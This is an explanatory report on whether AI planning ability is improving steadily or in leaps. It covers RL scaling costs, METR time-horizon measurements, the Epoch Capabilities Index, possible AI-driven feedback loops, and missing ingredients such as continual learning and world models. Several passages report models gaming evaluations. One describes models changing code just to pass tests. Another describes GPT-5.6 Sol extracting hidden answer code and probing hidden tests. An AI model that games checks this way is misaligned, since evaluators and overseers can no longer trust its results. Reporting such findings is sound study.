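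Scaling up RL still added little to the total cost of training at first, because developers had spent so little on it. Ord gives an example in which a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point in July 2025. Ord concluded that cheap gains from RL were nearly over.

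His estimates have several weaknesses. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, so he had to work from the spacing and slopes. The RL curves come from versions of a single mathematics competition. Thinking time also isn't fully separate from training, because a model needs training to use a long chain of thought well. Tang and colleagues trained their model on its shortest correct solutions, with redundant steps removed, so training can shorten a chain of thought as well as lengthen it.

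The rate of return can change too. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) comparing RL methods. They found that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

gain so far = total possible gain ÷ [1 + (*C*_mid ÷ *C*)^*B*]

*C* is the computing power used so far, *C*_mid is the amount that produces half the total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, a model achieves 9% of its possible gain at a tenth of *C*_mid and 91% at ten times *C*_mid. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

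Different methods had different ceilings. More precise arithmetic in the last layer of the network raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. Ord's estimates apply to developers spending more on roughly the same methods, so a better method or base model could make further RL worthwhile again. Models kept improving on planning puzzles after GPT-5, but developers haven't published enough to show how much of the improvement came from RL, longer thinking or better base models.

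The smooth curve may be compatible with the sudden jump that Sun and colleagues saw, because the two studies measured different things. Khatri and colleagues left the earliest part of training out of their fits and averaged results across 1,000 mathematics problems similar to those in training, while Sun and colleagues followed one family of puzzles that the model could not solve at first. An average over many kinds of problem can hide sudden jumps on individual kinds, as with the skills that Baherwani and colleagues' small network learned one at a time.

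RL on checkable answers therefore looks like an ingredient that was missing until about 2024, but one whose benefits depend on how much of it developers use. When a new method takes up 1% of the training budget, developers can increase it a hundredfold and only about double their total costs. Several steps of improvement can then arrive within months, which may look like a leap from outside. Once the method takes up most of the budget, each further step costs much more. To predict whether a new training method will cause a jump, forecasters should consider how cheaply developers can scale it up, as well as how well the first version works.

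### Training on longer tasks

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the creation of ChatGPT, said in a 2024 interview, Patel's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that most training data still covered single steps. He expected RL on whole projects to make models much better at long tasks. He also expected better models to need fewer examples to learn how to recover from mistakes.

He thought there might be "some phase transitions", after which models could deal with much longer tasks. He argued that people seem to use the same mental machinery to plan for a month or for ten years, because language can describe any length of time. But he did not expect long-task training to "unlock all capabilities" or produce human-level AI by itself. Other deficits would remain, perhaps including poor taste, trouble with ambiguity and more mundane problems with using software.

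The need for occasional success gives one reason to expect such a jump. Suppose developers use RL on 200-step plans, with 16 attempts at each and a reward only for a perfect plan:

| Accuracy per step | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of any success in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.004% | 0.06% |
| 97% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 98% | 2% | 25% |
| 99% | 13% | 90% |

On long tasks, RL has almost nothing to reinforce when the base model is 95% accurate per step, but at 99% the model solves nearly every problem at least once. A modest improvement in the base model can therefore make RL start to work, and RL can then raise accuracy further. Scale and a new training method together could raise accuracy faster than either would alone.

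Developers can make this threshold less sharp by starting with shorter tasks. A model with 95% accuracy per step completes a 20-step plan 36% of the time, which gives RL plenty of successes to reinforce. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses this kind of training mathematically. In its analysis, a model learns short tasks first, and practice on them keeps improving skills that longer tasks need. If the next tasks are much longer, rewards on them stay near zero for a long time and then rise rapidly. Including tasks of intermediate length should shorten this delay.

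Time is another obstacle when a task lasts hours or days. R1-Zero's training averaged just over a minute per step. If each step had to wait for eight-hour attempts, 10,400 steps would take nine and a half years, even with all the attempts in a step running at once. Developers can use fewer steps, reward partial progress or update the model while other attempts are still running. These methods could make training on long tasks practical, but they create more engineering problems. The leading companies keep most of their training data confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far those problems have been solved.

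Rewards are also harder to design. A program can check that a delivery plan is valid, but there is no reliable automatic test of whether a five-year research plan was good. Even in programming, where tests provide a check, models have changed code just to make the tests pass, according to Interconnects. Lambert named planning as the next skill to train after reasoning, and said that extending the length of tasks takes a lot of hard work at each stage. He thought developers needed reasoning training to continue the trend because improving their older methods would not have been enough. If he is right, steady growth in task length could depend on developers repeatedly finding new methods before the gains from the last one run out.

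## Has the length of tasks AI can complete followed a trend or broken from it?

The length of software tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, and growth sped up in about 2024. The evidence for a steeper trend is much stronger than the evidence for a sudden jump, but measurements of the newest models are too rough to be much evidence for or against either.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

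METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the organisation updates as new models appear, sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

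*P* = σ(β × log₂(*T*₅₀ ÷ *t*))

*P* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, *T*₅₀ is its 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6, an agent with a four-hour horizon completes 65% of two-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is about 48 minutes.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task near its horizon. When GPT-5 came out, METR put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

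Time horizons reflect planning to some extent, because METR avoids tasks that people could split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as one long task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems and the agent has to remember what it has tried.

An AI that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily better at planning. The task instructions already state a clear goal, and an agent can often work towards it step by step without planning far ahead. A task may also take people hours because they have to look up things that a language model remembers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in task length mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better logical reasoning and tool use.

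### From four minutes to a working week

In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, with a larger set of tasks. The first five rows below come from that release, and the others from later estimates.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
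| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | no reliable upper limit |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, or one to two months of progress, so the correction hardly changes the trend.

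The width of the intervals is a bigger problem. To find where an agent's success falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and the best models now complete most of the suite. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the times for the rest are estimates. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's David Rein has insisted that the results are very noisy. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

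Measurement uncertainty makes it unclear whether Opus 4.6 broke from the trend. By Lee's figures, its horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which came out about two months earlier. At the long-run rate, a doubling takes seven months, so AI Impacts' method gives a discontinuity of about five months. That estimate falls to zero if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its interval, and rises to nearly two years if it was at the top.

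METR has since changed what it tests. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks related to AI research, including one on judging conceptual arguments. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

On the new suite, the best models reportedly complete tasks that take people about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives this figure, crediting The Information, and names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of the models. It also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, which roughly agrees with the first figure. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon is 3.5 doublings above GPT-5's. That would take about 13 months at this rate, and Astra came out 13 months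 after GPT-5.

### Why the doubling times differ

The doubling times people quote, such as seven months, four months and 89 days, mostly describe different periods, so more than one can be right. In METR's January release, the doubling time was 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

A common estimate is that the length of tasks AI can complete has recently doubled every four months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentioned a possible acceleration to that rate in 2024, and the UK's AI Security Institute later calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks completed at an 80% success rate. Doubling every seven months multiplies task length by about 3.3 a year, doubling every four months by eight, and doubling every 89 days by 17.

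Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on METR's older suite and 89 days on the new one. Switching to the new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Still, progress probably did speed up. By Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months. It then rose to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in 14 months, doubling every three and a half months. The speedup began at about the time developers started training models to reason in writing.

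*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by METR's Ajeya Cotra, revisits her January forecast for the end of 2026. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by then. She guessed 24 hours, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40. If Astra's horizon really is a working week, AI is about one doubling ahead of the old trend, or about seven months of progress at the earlier rate. That lead built up over several models.

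### An index made from many tests

METR's results depend on one suite of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests instead. Any single test is useful only for a few years, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, linked tests together through models that had taken more than one of them. Their formula resembles the one that Huang and colleagues fitted to planning questions:

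expected score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, and a new model scores 90% on the easy test and 50% on a hard one. The formula can place both models and both tests on one scale, even if the old model never took the hard test. Only differences on the scale matter, because its zero point is arbitrary.

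The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for Astra in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score grew by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. That implies an earlier rate of slightly less than 8 points a year.

If there was a jump, the arrival of o1-preview is an obvious place to look. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024 and o1-preview scored 135.9 in September. The size of that step depends on the baseline:

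| Earlier rate of progress | Points a year | What 5.9 points equals | Discontinuity, after subtracting three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate implied by Epoch's speed-up | 7.9 | 9 months | 6 months |
| The actual rate from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.4 | 1.8 years | 1.5 years |

The lower rate may understate progress before o1-preview, because it is measured from GPT-4, which was probably ahead of the trend at its release. It may also be the rate people noticed at the time, since hardly any model beat GPT-4 by much for over a year.

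Both figures are far below the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. However, at 7.9 points a year, meeting that threshold would take a jump of 79 points, almost twice the rise from GPT-4 to Astra.

The step was also much smaller than the one on planning puzzles, where o1-preview's error rate on Blocksworld was about five years ahead of trend. This fits AI Impacts' finding that jumps are more common in narrow measures than in broad ones. Reasoning training helped much more with puzzles that earlier models could hardly do than with the average test.

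The index kept rising quickly after o1-preview, gaining 31 points in the two years to Astra, or about 15.5 a year. If o1-preview had been an isolated jump, progress should have slowed back to roughly the old rate. Task lengths show the same pattern. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months.

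### A jump, a steeper line or a feedback loop

A one-time jump in an AI's horizon differs from a switch to faster steady doubling, and both differ from growth that keeps accelerating because AI helps to build better AI. The three columns show these cases for a hypothetical agent whose horizon starts at one hour and at first doubles every six months. In the first, the horizon suddenly quadruples at month 12 and then grows at the old pace. In the second, it doubles every three months from month 12. In the third, each doubling takes a sixth less time than the one before.

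| Month | Jump | Steeper line | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 12 | 4 hours, then 16 | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 64 hours | 65 hours |
| 30 | 128 hours | 256 hours | about 900 hours |

At month 24 all three agents have almost the same horizon, so someone who tested them only at the start and at month 24 could not tell them apart. Six months later their horizons are very different. At month 36 the feedback formula gives an infinite horizon, so in reality something would have to slow the growth before then.

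METR found in 2025 that such an accelerating curve fitted its data no better than a plain exponential. But those data ended in March 2025, before most of the faster growth.

The answer can also depend on which models people include. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, progress could look like one step at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace. Once he adds Anthropic's unreleased models, it looks like a steeper line. If a company builds several models and releases only the last, its progress will look like a jump to outsiders.

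The trend has changed less at other developers. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Naam also thinks much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with its rivals.

The main evidence for a feedback loop comes from METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports their best guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of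 the speed-up. However, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the estimate covers "well specified tasks". Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. AI also did little to speed up research in a test described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Six models each had up to $10,000 to speed up an already highly optimised process for training a small language model, and the best improved it by about 1.5%. Even if AI did double Anthropic's pace, progress could then continue at a steady, faster rate. A feedback loop would require the pace to keep rising as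 the models improve, and a year of data is very little to judge that by.

### Halfway through, then all the way

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network. One model completed an average of 16 steps. The next model was the first to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of it did so in 6 of 10. Counting only completed attacks would make this ability seem to appear suddenly, even though the earlier model was already getting halfway on average.

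The numbers are consistent with fairly steady improvement. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that averaged 16 steps would fail about 4.7% of the time at each step and finish 22% of its attempts. It would need to lower that failure rate to 3.7% to finish 30% of its attempts, and to 1.6% to finish 60%.

Real steps are not equally hard, and a model may get stuck at the same difficult one every time. A single new skill could then take it from completing 16 steps on average to completing the whole attack. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate either success rate precisely. But the practical effect is sudden whichever explanation is right, because an attacker who completes half the steps may gain nothing.

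### Which work does the trend describe?

Most objections to METR's chart concern how long a task AI can complete, and these don't necessarily affect the trend. For example, METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it pays know less about each project than someone who works on it every day. Naam says an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error changed with the length of the task, which could well happen, since METR timed people on most short tasks but estimated the times for most long ones.

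Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR tested a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic. METR agrees that its tasks differ from real work in some ways. A program scores every task, no task involves other agents, and very few penalize a single mistake. The last difference matters especially for planning, because an agent that can try something, see it fail and try again doesn't need much foresight.

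The choice of fields is also narrow. METR found similar exponential trends in areas such as self-driving and computer use, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve without external tools. But it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

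In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus questions measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, and using a 50% success rate. Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. METR replies that it would need many more tasks to measure a 99% horizon, and that a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. It also finds that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to grow similarly.

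Cheating is a more recent problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. If newer models cheat more, undetected cheating could make the trend look steeper than it is.

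The objection most relevant to the trend concerns messy work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports coding agents' success rates on tasks from its own researchers. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates rose quickly but started low, given that METR had already estimated the best models' 50% horizon on its own task suite at 16 hours or more.

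Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives rough horizons. The 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling every five months, which is not much slower than on METR's tasks. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, which would mean one doubling every year and a half. These estimates are weak because each month's curve is fitted to only two points, and both 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved.

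Naam reaches a similar conclusion from more of OpenAI's data. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes at Google. He finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, agents have become much better at sometimes completing long, real tasks, but only slightly better at completing short ones dependably. Companies can use that progress on long tasks if people check the results, but they can't stop checking until agents are more dependable.

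Success rates also vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

METR's new tasks move further from work with checkable answers. One asked models to design new tests of AI, which requires deciding what is worth measuring. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But they rated the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". So there has been progress on this kind of judgement too, though METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to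 establish.

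## Which missing ingredients are named today, and would supplying one cause a leap?

Researchers who think today's models lack something essential for long plans mostly name one of four things: the ability to keep learning after training, an internal model of how the world responds to actions, the ability to learn from few examples, or an undiscovered brain-like algorithm. Models already have partial versions of the first three, and each seems to be just one of several weak abilities. Supplying any one of them would probably cause a jump on some kinds of work and change little on others. The fourth would cause a much broader leap, but hardly any direct evidence suggests that researchers are close to finding it.

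### Learning on the job

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after training has ended. Released language models normally lack it. Developers freeze a model's parameters, or weights, so it starts its thousandth project with the same weights as its first. By contrast, someone who joins a hospital building project in January knows by June which supplier delivers late and which inspector wants the drawings a week early, and plans around them.

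Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, called its absence a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and did not expect a solution within a few years, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed that the absence was a major obstacle.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the phrase "continual learning" shouldn't be necessary, because people always learn as they act. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his co-founder at the start-up Oak Lab argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always approximate and the agent has to keep updating it. On this view, a long plan based on fixed knowledge will go wrong as circumstances change.

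The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new changes its weights and can overwrite what it learned before. *Transformer* contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in fairly separate groups of neurons while the neocortex changes slowly. Some evidence suggests that larger language models forget more.

Developers have several partial solutions to forgetting. They can mix old training data with the new, or freeze the model and train a small set of extra weights, which works for small updates but not for large new skills. Google's Titans design keeps the main model frozen and adds a memory module that changes its own weights in response to surprising input. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method his group published in 2024. But that method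 mainly addressed a related problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, and the experiments used networks far smaller than frontier models.

If agents could learn fully from earlier projects, the improvement in planning would depend on how many fatal errors those lessons helped them avoid. Avoiding half could let an agent complete plans about twice as long, a gain that has recently taken about four months. Avoiding 90% could let it complete plans ten times as long, which would be a clear jump. The share of avoidable errors is probably high in an office with many unwritten rules and low in a mathematics problem, so the same advance could cause a leap in office work but not in mathematics.

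### A board game played ten times

Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses a test called EBR-bench to see whether models learn from experience. The models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card game about exploring a wilderness. The part of the game that Epoch uses has up to 21 achievable objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. At launch, models played 10 or 30 times and could take notes. Only the last fifth of their playthroughs counted, so they could use the rest for practice.

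Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs, and all scored far below an expert's 20 objectives. Newer models did somewhat better than older ones, but only because they started at a higher level.

The models had other problems besides bad memory. In this game, "fatigue" removes cards from a player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue, a player who acts at random loses 3.5, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1. The two models therefore got about eight rounds a day, compared with the expert's 15. They also tried few decks, although the best deck may allow twice as many objectives as the worst.

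Epoch then gave the models an experienced player's advice, which covered much of what they should have learned from practice. They achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives but still fell well short of the expert. If their only weakness had been a failure to learn, the advice should have closed most of the gap, so they seem to have been bad at acting on knowledge as well as acquiring it. A later, more detailed guide helped more, but it recommended a particular deck and listed the steps to follow, which left the models with less to plan.

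Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a better measure of learning, the difference between a model's score after practice and its score when it has only two playthroughs and both count. In July, this difference was either negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other frontier models were gaining two or three. The models learned by taking notes, without any change to their weights during play, and Epoch has observed that more capable models take better notes.

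The July result may also have understated what models could do. Generality Labs, which audited the test for Epoch, concluded that the way the test handled notes and old context prevented models from showing their full ability. GPT-5.5 scored 13 percentage points higher, a gain of almost three objectives, when the software summarised its earlier play more often.

GPT-6 Astra's score, by contrast, jumped because the model built a strategy around one card that lets a player bypass much of the game's fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card, but not to its full potential. The best human tester had used the same strategy as Astra, which achieved a perfect score in over half its attempts, according to Epoch AI's October update. Epoch has since banned the card because it wants to measure learning more broadly, not whether a model can find one trick.

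This leap on a measure came from one good idea about one game. Planning problems often have such tricks, so a model that gets slightly better at finding them may improve very suddenly on a particular test. That improvement is weak evidence of how well the model will plan in a game without such a trick.

Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests learning across six sequences of related tasks, in which earlier tasks contain lessons for later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the earlier tasks simply left in its context, ranked highest of the 12 systems tested. The same model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gained just as much from experience but scored slightly lower overall and cost more to run. More elaborate software around a model therefore doesn't necessarily help it learn.

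### Can scale and long contexts do the same job?

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, by Dwarkesh Patel, summarises the main reply to people who, like him, think models need continual learning. AI companies are betting that RL on millions of checkable tasks will teach models general skills, including how to make progress on an open-ended project for weeks. Continual learning would then be unnecessary, because a model could keep everything it learned about a job in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Employers often say a new employee takes six months to become useful, so this argument depends on whether six months of experience could fit in the window.

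A rough calculation suggests that length is not the main obstacle. An employee who reads and hears 50,000 words a day would take in 6.25 million words, or about 8 million tokens, over 125 working days. Transformer puts the longest windows of several companies at 1 to 2 million tokens, so two or three doublings would be enough for the text, though not for everything the employee sees. It is less certain that a model could use so much text well.

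Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". He told Patel in an interview that models may do worse with long contexts because developers train them on shorter ones. It seems developers could fix this by training on longer contexts.

Patel draws a less hopeful conclusion from the same remark. He asks how practice on office tasks will teach a model to build a company if skills learned on short tasks don't carry over to long ones. Amodei and Patel could both be right, because training on longer tasks may solve the problem where such tasks are available, and Patel is mostly worried about work where they aren't.

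Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has put more emphasis on thinking time. In October 2025 he said that models could handle tasks of about five hours, and that OpenAI expected to extend this through better algorithms and much more computing power per problem. He thought it could be worth using entire data centres on a major scientific question. More thinking can make up for a lack of experience when the answer follows from what the model already knows, as in mathematics, but it can't reveal whether a particular supplier delivers on time.

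Patel's main answer is that a skill has to be "grindable" as well as checkable. A skill is grindable if developers can run thousands of attempts from the same starting point in a simulator that is cheap to run. Programming is ideal because every attempt can have its own copy of the software. Ordering something from a website is just as easy to check, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that practised on its checkout page. Patel thinks this partly explains why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming.

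Developers can build imitation websites, and Patel expects rapid progress once AI can build accurate ones itself. He sees no such solution for starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. If RL needed 16 attempts at each of 1,000 business problems, the developer would have to run 16,000 businesses, each for the two years it took to succeed or fail. It also couldn't restart any of them under the same conditions, because customers and competitors would have changed.

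If Patel is right, planning could keep improving quickly in programming and mathematics but slowly in politics and business. A method that learned from a few real attempts could then produce a leap in those slower fields. The leap might be especially large because models already do so much work. Ten thousand copies of a model working full time would get 10,000 working years of experience every year. Privacy rules and business secrets would limit how much of it developers could pool, but even a hundredth would be more than a human planner gets in a career.

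Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, expects language models to transform the world even if they never learn continually. Lambert, also quoted there, expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Lambert's prediction is stronger because it implies that there is no missing ingredient to supply.

### Predicting what an action will do

A world model predicts the state that will follow an action, as the function γ does in the formal definition of planning. A planner with a good world model can reject a bad action without trying it. Yann LeCun, the critic who emphasised compounding errors, has argued since 2022 that machines should learn world models mostly by observing. In his view, these models should predict the important features of a situation rather than every detail, and machines should use them to plan at several levels.

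LeCun's usual example is a trip from an office in New York to Paris. A traveller first plans to get to the airport and catch a flight, rather than planning the whole trip as a sequence of muscle movements. Getting to the airport means going down to the street and finding a taxi, and going down to the street means standing up and walking to the door.

Planning in levels can greatly reduce the number of sequences a planner has to consider. With ten possible actions at each of 12 steps, there are 10¹², or a trillion, possible sequences. Suppose instead that the planner first chooses four intermediate goals, with ten options for each, and then plans three steps towards each goal. It has to consider 10⁴ sequences of goals and 4 × 10³ short sequences of actions, or 14,000 possibilities in all. The reduction depends on choosing intermediate goals that are achievable, because the planner has to start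 again if it can't reach one.

Levels also help with prediction errors. If a world model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, it gets all 50 steps of a journey right only about 8% of the time. If the planner could describe the same journey as five larger steps and predict each equally well, it would get all five right about 77% of the time. A method for learning good intermediate goals could therefore cause a large jump in planning ability, whereas gradual improvements to a world model would lengthen plans gradually.

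Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is less critical of language models than LeCun. He has said that developers should scale current systems as far as they can, and that one or two more breakthroughs may be necessary. He has named long-term planning and continual learning among the gaps in current systems.

DeepMind has built partial versions of a world model. MuZero, described in 2019, learned to predict what mattered about each move in chess, Go and Atari games, and used those predictions to plan without being given the rules. Genie 3, from 2025, generates landscapes that a user can explore, but they stay consistent for only a few minutes. If such models become accurate enough, they could also provide some of the cheap practice that Patel says is missing, at least for physical tasks.

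LeCun's former team at Meta came closer to his proposal with V-JEPA 2 in 2025. It trained on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of robot recordings, and could use the resulting world model to plan how a robot arm should pick up unfamiliar objects. For longer jobs, such as picking up an object and putting it in a particular place, people had to supply the intermediate goals as images.

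Language models, by contrast, can easily divide a trip to Paris into stages, but they have often been bad at tracking exactly what each action does, as their failures in Sokoban corridors showed. Recent models seem to be overcoming this weakness too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra invented a compact notation for the rules and current state of puzzle games that came without instructions. When it could also run code, it wrote a program to find its way through one maze, then added programs for combat and for predicting the movements of patrols. Another of its programs compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

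Astra therefore had a world model, though it built much of it in text and code instead of learning it from video. LeCun could reply that this works only because puzzle games, unlike the physical world, have short, exact rules. But language models have begun to improve at physical tasks too. According to figures from Anthropic in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for the previous version. It outperformed most systems built specifically to control robots. Controlling a simulated robot is still much easier than controlling a real one in a kitchen.

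The same article describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 other agents for eight days and produced a working operating system. Dividing a project among agents is a form of hierarchical planning, though one success doesn't show how often such projects fail. Current systems therefore seem to have world models and hierarchical planning to some degree, with large differences between fields.

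### Learning from few examples

Sutskever puts more weight on another weakness, telling Patel in a November 2025 interview that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. He expects a second student, who does very well after only 100 hours of practice, to have the better career. He also pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours.

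Patel estimates that models in training learn about a millionth as efficiently as people do. This matters for planning because long plans provide few examples. An engineer may work on only ten large buildings in a career and has to learn something useful from each.

Learning from few examples overlaps with continual learning, and each is much less useful without the other. A model that could update its weights on the job but needed a thousand examples of every lesson would learn almost nothing from six months on a building site. If a model instead understood lessons immediately but forgot them when the project ended, it would have to relearn them on the next one. Solving the first of these problems, whichever it is, might therefore improve planning only modestly, and solving the second might then improve it much more.

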